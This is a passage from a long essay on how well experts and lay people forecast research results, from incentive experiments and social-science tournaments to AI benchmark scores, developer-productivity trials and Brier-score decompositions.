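| Undergraduates | 188 | 116 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 129 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
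| Online workers | 272 | 170 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. In a typical condition, 37% of experts came closer to the result than the average forecast did, but they were usually different experts in each condition. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error from 169 to 114 points, nearly three quarters of the reduction from averaging all 208.

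Individual experts clearly had lower errors than individual online workers. Matching one expert took the average of five workers' forecasts, and even the average of all 762 workers was less accurate than an average of five experts. But by rank correlation, individual workers were as good as individual experts, and the workers' average was better than the experts' average.

A simple rule would have been more accurate than a typical individual expert. The three results that every forecaster saw average 1,908, and entering that number for all 15 conditions would have produced an average error of 129 points, compared with 169 for a typical expert. However, most experts had some idea of which bonuses worked best, which the rule can't predict because it gives every condition the same forecast.

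### Why experts led on only one measure

A quarter of the online workers gave forecasts that averaged at least 200 points below the true average, but almost no experts did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the workers' forecasts may have been so low because the sliders started towards the left. If so, the experts were more accurate partly because they were more willing to move a slider a long way, or because they made better use of the three results on the page.

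DellaVigna and Pope describe a forecast with a simple model:

forecast = result + error shared by the group + forecaster's own offset + noise

The offset affects the absolute error but not the rank order. For example, the physician forecast four test scores 20 points too low but in the right order. DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model with two types of forecaster. The better type was 25 points too low on average, with noise that had a standard deviation of 163 points. The worse type was 193 points too low on average, and its noise had a standard deviation of 358 points. The model put 89% of the experts in the better type, compared with 32% of the online workers.

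The online workers' average forecast ranked the conditions better than the experts' average did (0.95 against 0.83), even though the workers' forecasts were noisier. The larger number of workers doesn't explain this, because random groups of 208 workers scored 0.94. Averaging removes noise but not shared mistakes, and the workers seem to have shared fewer mistakes about which bonuses work.

The experts' largest shared mistake was expecting workers to try less hard for the smallest bonus, 1 cent per 1,000 points, than after a polite request with no money. The bonus actually raised scores by 143 points more than the request did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that shared errors like this can come from a common misreading of earlier research, which people who haven't read that research can't make.

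### Picking better forecasters

None of the usual signs of expertise identified the more accurate academics. Associate and full professors had larger errors than assistant professors, though the differences were not significant after DellaVigna and Pope accounted for citations and field. Academics with more citations were no more accurate, and neither were those working in psychology or behavioural economics. Academics who had published on a condition's subject were no better at forecasting it, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 9 points.

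Familiarity with the setting didn't make forecasts more accurate either. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their research did about as well as those who hadn't. DellaVigna and Pope also had some of the online forecasters spend ten minutes on the key-pressing task before forecasting. These forecasters' errors were 24 points larger than those of forecasters who had spent the time on something else.

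The academics expected the 15 most cited experts to be more accurate than the rest and PhD students to be less accurate, but they were wrong about both.

A single test question better predicted who would forecast accurately. The forecasters knew that workers scored 2,029 when paid 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 when paid 10 cents, so with some thought they could tell that 4 cents would probably produce a score in between. Online workers whose forecast for 4 cents was 100 points closer to the result were also about 31 points closer in the other conditions. The figure was 24 points for students and 10 for experts.

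DellaVigna and Pope combined this question with measures such as time spent and stated confidence to predict who would be accurate. They fitted the method on nine tenths of each group, applied it to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone, so that they never tested the method on the data used to build it. They then selected the top fifth of each group by predicted accuracy.

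| Forecasters | Error of an average of 20 people |
|---|---|
| All academic experts | 101 |
| Top fifth of students | 76 |
| Top fifth of online workers | 81 |

Individually, the selected students also beat the experts, while the selected online workers nearly matched them. The top fifth of experts, chosen in the same way, were no more accurate than the experts as a whole. The online workers are better evidence that selected lay people can beat experts, because the students included economics PhD students, who are not really lay people.

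DellaVigna and Pope call the selected people superforecasters, but they were selected mostly on one question, while the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had track records of a year or more. The question also seems to have worked partly by removing people whose forecasts were too low for every condition, since it was less useful for identifying who would rank the conditions well. It is still useful for getting accurate numbers from a cheap online panel.

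### Social change during the pandemic

The button-pressing forecasts took most people less than half an hour. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues gave social scientists a more serious task and much more time. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams forecast 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, and racial and gender bias.

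In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months for whichever measures they chose. A sample of 802 American lay people received the same data. Each forecaster's score was their average error divided by the typical month-to-month change in the past data, so lower scores are better. If support for a party usually moved by 1 percentage point a month and a team's forecasts were off by 3 points on average, the team scored 3.

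The researchers found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the scientists and the lay people. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four measures: life satisfaction, political polarisation and two measures of bias about women and careers. In a second analysis, the researchers found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction, and evidence of no difference for eight measures.

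The scientists did slightly better than that result suggests. Their errors were lower than the lay people's on 11 of the 12 measures, and the estimates are imprecise. For positive emotion on social media, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a slight advantage for lay people to a very large advantage for the scientists. However, the main test compared the teams of scientists with individual lay people, even though the researchers describe the lay forecasts as the wisdom of the crowd. The lay people's average forecast would have been harder to beat if their separate mistakes partly cancelled out.

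The scientists also had trouble beating three simple methods: predicting the historical average, continuing a straight-line trend, and a "random walk", which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past. They were significantly better than all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second, which started in November 2020 and had 120 teams. Beating all three is hard because a forecaster can't know beforehand which will do best. But even among the five best forecasts for each measure, the straight-line trend had a smaller error about half the time.

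The more accurate teams tended to use past data and simple statistical models, and to include people from several disciplines. About 40% of the forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these were no more accurate than the lay people's, while forecasts that used data were more accurate. Teams were also more accurate if a member had published on the subject or had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament, but each of these explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

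To count as social scientists, team members needed only a bachelor's degree in the behavioural, social or computer sciences, although people with doctorates made about 70% of the forecasts. The pandemic was also an unusually hard time to forecast, and the researchers accept that social scientists might do better in normal years.

### Which findings will replicate

Forecasters can also predict whether an experiment will give the same result when other researchers repeat it. The answer is yes or no, so lay people can't go wrong by misjudging the scale. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also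 told how strong the original evidence was.

Fourteen of the 27 findings replicated, so someone who said "yes" every time would have been right 52% of the time. The 59% is therefore a small improvement, but the group was more accurate on findings where people largely agreed. In a blog post about the study, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers sorted the findings by how confident people were. People largely agreed that ten would replicate and four would fail, and they were right about nine of the ten and all of the four. They were divided on the other 13.

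The group misjudged only one finding, that people feel worse about their own lives after comparing themselves with someone whom everybody respects. It sounds plausible but didn't replicate. In general, though, plausibility was a good guide. *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to be replicated successfully". A lay person can often recognise a counterintuitive finding without knowing any psychology.

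*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which experts used surveys and prediction markets to forecast whether 103 findings would replicate, and found that the experts also had useful information on this task. But much of that information may have been available from the original p-value alone (the chance of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect). The blog Replication Index tested a rule that a finding will replicate if its original p-value is below 0.005. The rule correctly predicted the results for 72% of the findings, one finding fewer than the experts' prediction markets.

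We can't compare the markets' success rate directly with the lay people's 67%, because they forecast different findings and a market combines many people's views. Both results still suggest that the strength of the original evidence matters a lot. Experts know to look for it, and lay people can use it if someone explains what it means.

### Which political messages persuade people

In one study, political campaigners, whose job is to change people's minds, were no better than lay people at predicting how persuasive political messages would be. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested both groups on 172 messages about 21 political issues, and both did barely better than chance. The campaigners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no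 better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

Forecasters may do poorly because they know little or because the options they are comparing have similar effects. If most of the messages on an issue changed about the same number of minds, nobody could reliably say which was best, and a campaign would gain little by paying a consultant to choose one. The button-pressing experiment was easier in this respect, because the scores ranged from 1,602 to 2,188 and each was accurate to within about 50 points.

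In a smaller test reported in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and lay people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, although all three groups overestimated the effects. The lay people may just have overestimated more, in which case the experts' advantage would again be in predicting how large the effects are rather than which message works best.

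### Would experts do better on home ground?

One objection to these studies is that they put experts at a disadvantage. Academics have little to lose from a bad forecast about key presses. Many of them are unfamiliar with the setting, and they have probably never found out how accurate their forecasts of this kind are. Many of the psychologists who made predictions about the pandemic in the media were also speaking outside their own area, according to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023). A doctor who forecasts badly in an online survey may still be very good at forecasting how a patient will recover.

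Low stakes are probably not the main problem. DellaVigna and Pope offered 258 online workers up to $5 each for accuracy, instead of a small chance of winning up to $100, but this didn't improve their forecasts. A bonus helped only slightly in the German experiment on school spending. Neither study varied the experts' pay, but the academics who spent longer on the button-pressing forecasts were no more accurate than those who finished in under ten minutes. The Forecasting Collaborative offered its teams publicity and co-authorship but no money for accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have helped some teams.

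Familiarity with a subject improved forecasts in some cases but not others. Publishing on a topic did not help in forecasting key presses and helped only a little in forecasting social change. Academics and practitioners forecast the effects of mask messages better than lay people did, but campaigners, whose job is persuasion, were no better than lay people at forecasting the effects of political messages.

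The lack of feedback is a more convincing explanation. Campaigners can spend decades writing messages without finding out which ones worked, because an election result also depends on the candidates, the economy and the opposing campaign. DellaVigna and Pope cite research showing that taxi drivers make better decisions as they gain experience and that teachers improve over their first few years. Taxi drivers find out how much they earned at the end of every shift. Academics rarely write down what they expect an experiment to find, so they can't check whether they were right. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that more practice with feedback would make academics' forecasts much better.

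The Forecasting Collaborative provides a limited test of this idea. After six months, the researchers showed the original teams how their forecasts compared with what had happened and let them submit new ones. The new forecasts were much more accurate. But teams that joined at that point, with no earlier mistakes to learn from, were just as accurate. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the six extra months of data, which both sets of teams had.

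But the teams got only one round of feedback, while a weather forecaster gets hundreds a year. A team that was wrong about the first months of a pandemic may have learned nothing useful about the next six months. Teams with experience of earlier tournaments did slightly better, perhaps because practice helped or because good forecasters are more likely to enter tournaments.

These results are therefore a poor guide to experts who forecast the same kind of event every week and quickly learn the outcome. They are a better guide to the experts people usually ask about a new experiment, such as a professor who has studied motivation for thirty years but may have made very few forecasts that anyone checked.

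## Forecasting AI evaluation results

People who work on AI get much faster feedback than political campaigners do. New models come out every few weeks with benchmark scores, so a researcher who wrote down a forecast can soon check it. If experts in other fields forecast badly because they lack feedback, AI experts should be unusually good at forecasting the next model's scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

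Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in at least one of the subjects. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

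The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the report and gives the results for four questions about AI. Three were about how well AI systems would score on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

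| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The AI experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. In forecasts for later years, the experts also generally expected AI to reach capability benchmarks somewhat sooner than the other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

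### How the groups could still be level

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that only four of the 38 questions, about a tenth, were about AI. If the experts had been half a standard deviation more accurate on those four and no more or less accurate on the other 34, their overall lead would have been 0.05 standard deviations (4 × 0.5 ÷ 38).

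The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

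In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The AI experts may have understood LLMs better, or people may tend to expect a lot from their chosen field. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple forecasts, one of no change and one that continued the current trend.

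These results are compatible because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a question asks whether a country will use a nuclear weapon by 2024, and none does. If the no-change rule gives a probability of 0%, an expert 3% and a member of the public 20%, their Brier scores are 0, 0.0009 and 0.04. The expert scores much better than the member of the public but slightly worse than the rule. The no-change rule would have scored very badly on the AI benchmark questions, but there were too few of them to cancel its advantage elsewhere.

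The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend line. These comparisons cover all subjects together, so they don't establish that a trend line would have beaten the experts on AI.

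### One surprise or four

The experts' lead on AI looks decisive if we treat the four outcomes as independent. Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives a chance of about 0.2% that all four would happen under the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% under the superforecasters', which would make the outcomes 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

But the four outcomes were not independent, because LLMs improved faster than nearly everybody expected, which raised all the scores. In the extreme case, where any AI progress sufficient for an Olympiad gold medal also produces the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four outcomes equals the chance of the gold medal. The experts put that chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of less than 4. The true ratio is probably somewhere between this and the ratio for independent outcomes. The results favour the experts,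 but someone who was only a little more optimistic about AI in the summer of 2022 would have looked just as knowledgeable.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, covers newer questions and a broader group of people. Its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

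A five-year forecast came true almost immediately. But a reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, the forecast of 14% amounts to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, so GPT-5.2 may have been somewhat lucky.

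The rules for settling the question also favour high forecasts. The benchmark's problems change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the final answer will be at least 33% even if later models do worse on later problems. Later low scores therefore can't offset a lucky high one. A forecaster who had noticed the small test and this rule would have had good reason to forecast above 14%, even without knowing more about how LLMs work.

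The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, included a question about time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

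METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If the question counts the longest horizon measured by December, the public's forecast is already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are only 18 to 24 minutes above the May measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) notes that the time horizon for tasks a model completes half the time doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At the same pace, the 80% horizon would reach about six hours by the end of the year.

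The three groups' forecasts differ by at most half an hour, and all of them may be hours too low. If so, the most accurate group will be the one whose forecast was slightly higher than the others'. The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a comparison of the LEAP groups' accuracy yet.

### The AI Digest survey

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

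| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
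| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. Predicting no change would have been off by 40. People were also well calibrated on benchmarks. When they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, it did so 81% of the time, averaged over the five benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue.

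The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but this was partly an accident of timing. On 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

Revenue was harder to forecast because it grew so fast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

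The survey provides little evidence on whether professional background affected forecasting accuracy. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Binksmith and colleagues collected this information partly to compare AI experts with other respondents, but Epoch AI's analysis reports accuracy only by when people expected AI to outperform humans at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. This difference is tiny given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant.

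AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, so even those who had never worked in AI probably followed the field closely. Comparing them with respondents who had worked in AI would therefore have been a poor test of lay forecasting.

### Biologists forecasting biological risk

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating would go from "medium" to "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition of meaningfully helping people with only basic training. But OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question could no longer be settled. The forecasts on this question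 can therefore be scored only if Epoch AI's judgment is accepted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risks from LLMs asked biology experts and superforecasters when models would match virologists. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much LLMs could help. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice is dangerous, but may know no more than anyone else about how quickly LLMs improve.

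### Predicting how much AI helps programmers

Evaluations can also measure how AI affects people's work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. They also asked the developers and two groups of outside experts to forecast how AI would change the time a task took.

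| Forecasters | Forecast change in time | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 58 points |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 43 points |
| The developers, looking back afterwards | −20% | 39 points |
| **Result** | **+19%** | |

AI made the developers slower, although all the groups had expected it to make them faster. The machine learning experts, who included people from leading AI companies, were no more accurate than the economists. They had detailed information about the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. Under the payment formula, a forecast equal to their average would have earned about $20.

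Both groups of experts may have relied on earlier research. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI sped up coding tasks by 56% and 21%. Those figures average 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts forecast. The match may be a coincidence, but anyone who knew those studies had good reason to expect a large speed-up. However, the earlier studies used artificial tasks, while the developers in Becker and colleagues' study worked on large projects they already understood, so the AI had less to contribute.

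Like the physician forecasting test scores, the developers were more accurate about differences between tasks than about the overall level. Their estimates of how long each task would take with AI correlated at 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would be most useful, since it slowed them down most on the tasks where they expected the smallest savings and did not slow them down where they expected the biggest.

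Doing the work barely corrected the developers' estimate of AI's overall effect on their speed, probably because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Even people who use a tool every day can lack the feedback they need to judge its effect. For example, a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes without it.

METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had been in the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk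 of having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part at all.

The experts' forecasts were about tools from early 2025, so they were still inaccurate despite this later result. But a forecast that was wrong by 57 points one year might have been close the next, so a single trial is weak evidence of who understands AI.

In the second experiment, developers seem to have been right about which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

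People who know about past overestimates may give more cautious estimates themselves. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated that AI made them work three times as fast. METR also asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup. METR suspects that its staff were thinking of earlier studies in which people had overestimated AI's benefits.

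### Which research idea will work better

AI researchers make a different kind of forecast when they decide which ideas to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of forecast using pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting an LLM to ignore its safety training. The task is to predict which method scored better on most of the benchmarks in the original paper.

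Wen and colleagues compared researchers with a version of GPT-4.1 on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Wen and colleagues had trained the model on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it could look up older papers.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 (48.9%) |
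| The best researcher on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| The trained model | 29 (64.4%) |

The researchers' majority vote was no better than chance. Wen and colleagues describe 60% accuracy as a ceiling for human performance, but they got that figure by picking the best researcher on each topic after seeing the results. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average. So the 60% is not evidence that even the best researchers could do better than chance.

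The researchers' agreement isn't strong evidence of skill either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 68.75% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

The trained model got 29 of 45 pairs right, only seven more than the researchers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Its 77% score on the full test of 1,585 pairs is better evidence of its accuracy. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6%, but guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

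Wen and colleagues scored the models more harshly than the people. They showed each pair to the models in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, while the people judged each pair only once. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. Wen and colleagues say that leading models without the special training did no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1, one of those models, scored 51.9% with the same access to older papers. If it changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it would have been right on 65% of the rest.

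Training gave the model thousands of forecasts of the same kind, each followed by the correct answer, which human researchers almost never get. General knowledge may have been necessary too. When Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same examples, it reached only 53.7%, perhaps because it was weaker or lacked knowledge of recent research. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller models trained this way matched or outperformed leading models, which supports the value of such training.

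Human researchers might also improve after seeing a few hundred such pairs with answers, but nobody in the study had that chance. In practice, researchers can discuss an idea, run a small trial and drop it if the first results are poor. The researchers in the study were bad at predicting results from a short description, but that is only part of deciding what to work on.

### What knowledge of AI adds to a trend line

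A trend line is hard to beat because it reflects everything that has raised scores so far, whether or not anyone understands it. To forecast more accurately, a forecaster has to know something that past scores don't yet reflect.

AI experts sometimes have an advantage over lay forecasters. FrontierMath was only weeks old when AI Digest's survey opened, so there was little trend to extrapolate. Someone who understood why the newest models were getting better at mathematics had a reason to expect a big jump before o3 produced one. That advantage ends once the result is public, because lay forecasters can then use it too.

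Experts may also know which trend to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so she expected progress to speed up. A month later she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too low, which implies she should have gone even further above the trend.

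The year before, she had overestimated the scores on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, but underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion. If one of the best forecasters in a group of 421 is too high one year and too low the next, it is hard to tell from one year's results whether someone understands AI progress or happened to guess its speed correctly.

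Knowledge of how a test works may be easier to use. SWE-bench scores ended well short of the survey's median forecast, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above the highest score that seemed possible. A major update changed most OSWorld tasks halfway through the year. A software engineer could take such limits and changes into account by reading the documentation, but so could a careful lay person.

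Inside knowledge can also mislead forecasters. The best reported score on Cybench was 82%, 20 points above the median forecast. Many respondents had reasoned, as an insider might, that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because such scores might suggest that their models were dangerous. Epoch AI thinks this argument was one of the main reasons people guessed too low, along with their failure to extrapolate from earlier scores.

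### How few results there are

These studies provide very few chances to compare AI experts with lay people.

| Source | Whose accuracy it compares | AI results to score |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk tournament | Experts and superforecasters | 4 |
| LEAP | Nobody's so far | None final |
| AI Digest survey | People expecting human-level AI sooner or later | 5 benchmarks |
| METR's first trial | Developers, machine learning experts and economists | 1 |
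| Wen and colleagues | Researchers and LLMs | 45 pairs |

The tournament's educated public is the only lay group with an accuracy score, and its figure of 1.82 standard deviations covers all subjects combined. The public may have been far behind the superforecasters on rare disasters but close to them on AI, where the superforecasters did badly. The economists in METR's trial were lay people in machine learning and did as well as the machine learning experts, but they were compared on a single result that nearly everyone got wrong.

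Larger panels wouldn't solve this. Asking 4,000 people about four benchmarks measures each group's beliefs precisely, but it still yields only four outcomes, and one unexpectedly good model can raise them all. If AI experts came closer to the result than lay people on 60% of questions, researchers would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the experts came closer on 70%, researchers would still need nearly 50.

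The tournament's next group of forecasts comes due in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. But these forecasts were also made in 2022, so they will still reflect whatever people misjudged then. Researchers would learn more by asking experts and lay people every few months about many different kinds of test, including some on which progress has stalled, so that a group couldn't do well just by being optimistic.

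## When relying on more information helps and when it hurts

Experts usually have more information than lay people. A physician forecasting how a new chatbot will score on questions about medicines might consider which drugs are easy to confuse, which topics medical students find hard and how badly the previous model answered questions about paracetamol. A patient might just assume the new model will be slightly better than the previous one. The physician's extra information improves the forecast only if it is related to the score and the physician gives it roughly the right weight.

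### The lens model

The psychologists Egon Brunswik and Kenneth Hammond developed the lens model, which describes how people judge an outcome they can't see directly. A judge uses some of the available pieces of information, called cues, and ignores others, and only some cues are related to the outcome. To be accurate, the judge must use cues that are related to the outcome, weight them suitably, and apply those weights consistently.

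Using another cue can make a judgement worse even if the cue predicts the outcome a little. Suppose the physician forecasts how well the new model will do on many medical topics. The previous model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the new model's. The physician also considers how hard medical students find each topic, and this difficulty is unrelated to the previous model's scores. The table shows the correlation between the physician's forecasts and the new scores under three ways of using the cues.

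| Correlation of students' difficulty with the new scores | Using only the old scores | Giving both cues equal weight | Giving both cues the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The extra cue never does any harm when the cues are weighted optimally, but when they are weighted equally, it is worth using only if its correlation with the new scores is at least about 0.25. A physician who has taught students for years could easily give too much weight to which topics students find hard, while the patient can't make that mistake because they don't know which topics those are.

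### Slope and scatter

Researchers can rarely see which cues a forecaster used, but they can look for the effects. In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates published a way of splitting the Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) that helps with this. It has two main parts:

- Slope is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average forecast for events that didn't. It measures how far forecasts move with outcomes. Perfect forecasts have a slope of 1, and forecasts unrelated to the outcomes have a slope of about 0.
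- Scatter is how much the forecasts vary among events that happened, and among events that didn't. It is the average of the two variances, weighted by the number of events in each group, and measures how far forecasts move for no good reason.

The split also includes bias, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Uncertainty is again the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that didn't. Yates's formula then simplifies to:

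Brier score = uncertainty × (1 − slope)² + scatter + bias²

In the earlier example of 20 tests, the new model succeeded on half. The physician's forecasts were all 100% or 0%, and the patient's were all 60% or 40%. Neither forecaster had any bias.

| Forecaster | Average forecast when the model succeeded | Average forecast when it failed | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
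| Physician | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Patient | 52% | 48% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The physician's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.21 = 0.30. The physician had much better cues than the patient but scored worse because forecasts of 100% and 0% produced so much scatter. With worthless cues, the physician's slope would have been 0, the scatter 0.25 and the Brier score 0.50.

### Finance students who knew more and forecast worse

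Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, used this kind of split to find out why people with more training sometimes forecast worse. They followed up a 1972 experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast share prices over 20 weeks. Only three did better than they would have by giving every range of price changes the same probability. Statisticians did best, stock market experts came second and bankers did worst, so accuracy didn't simply fall as expertise rose.

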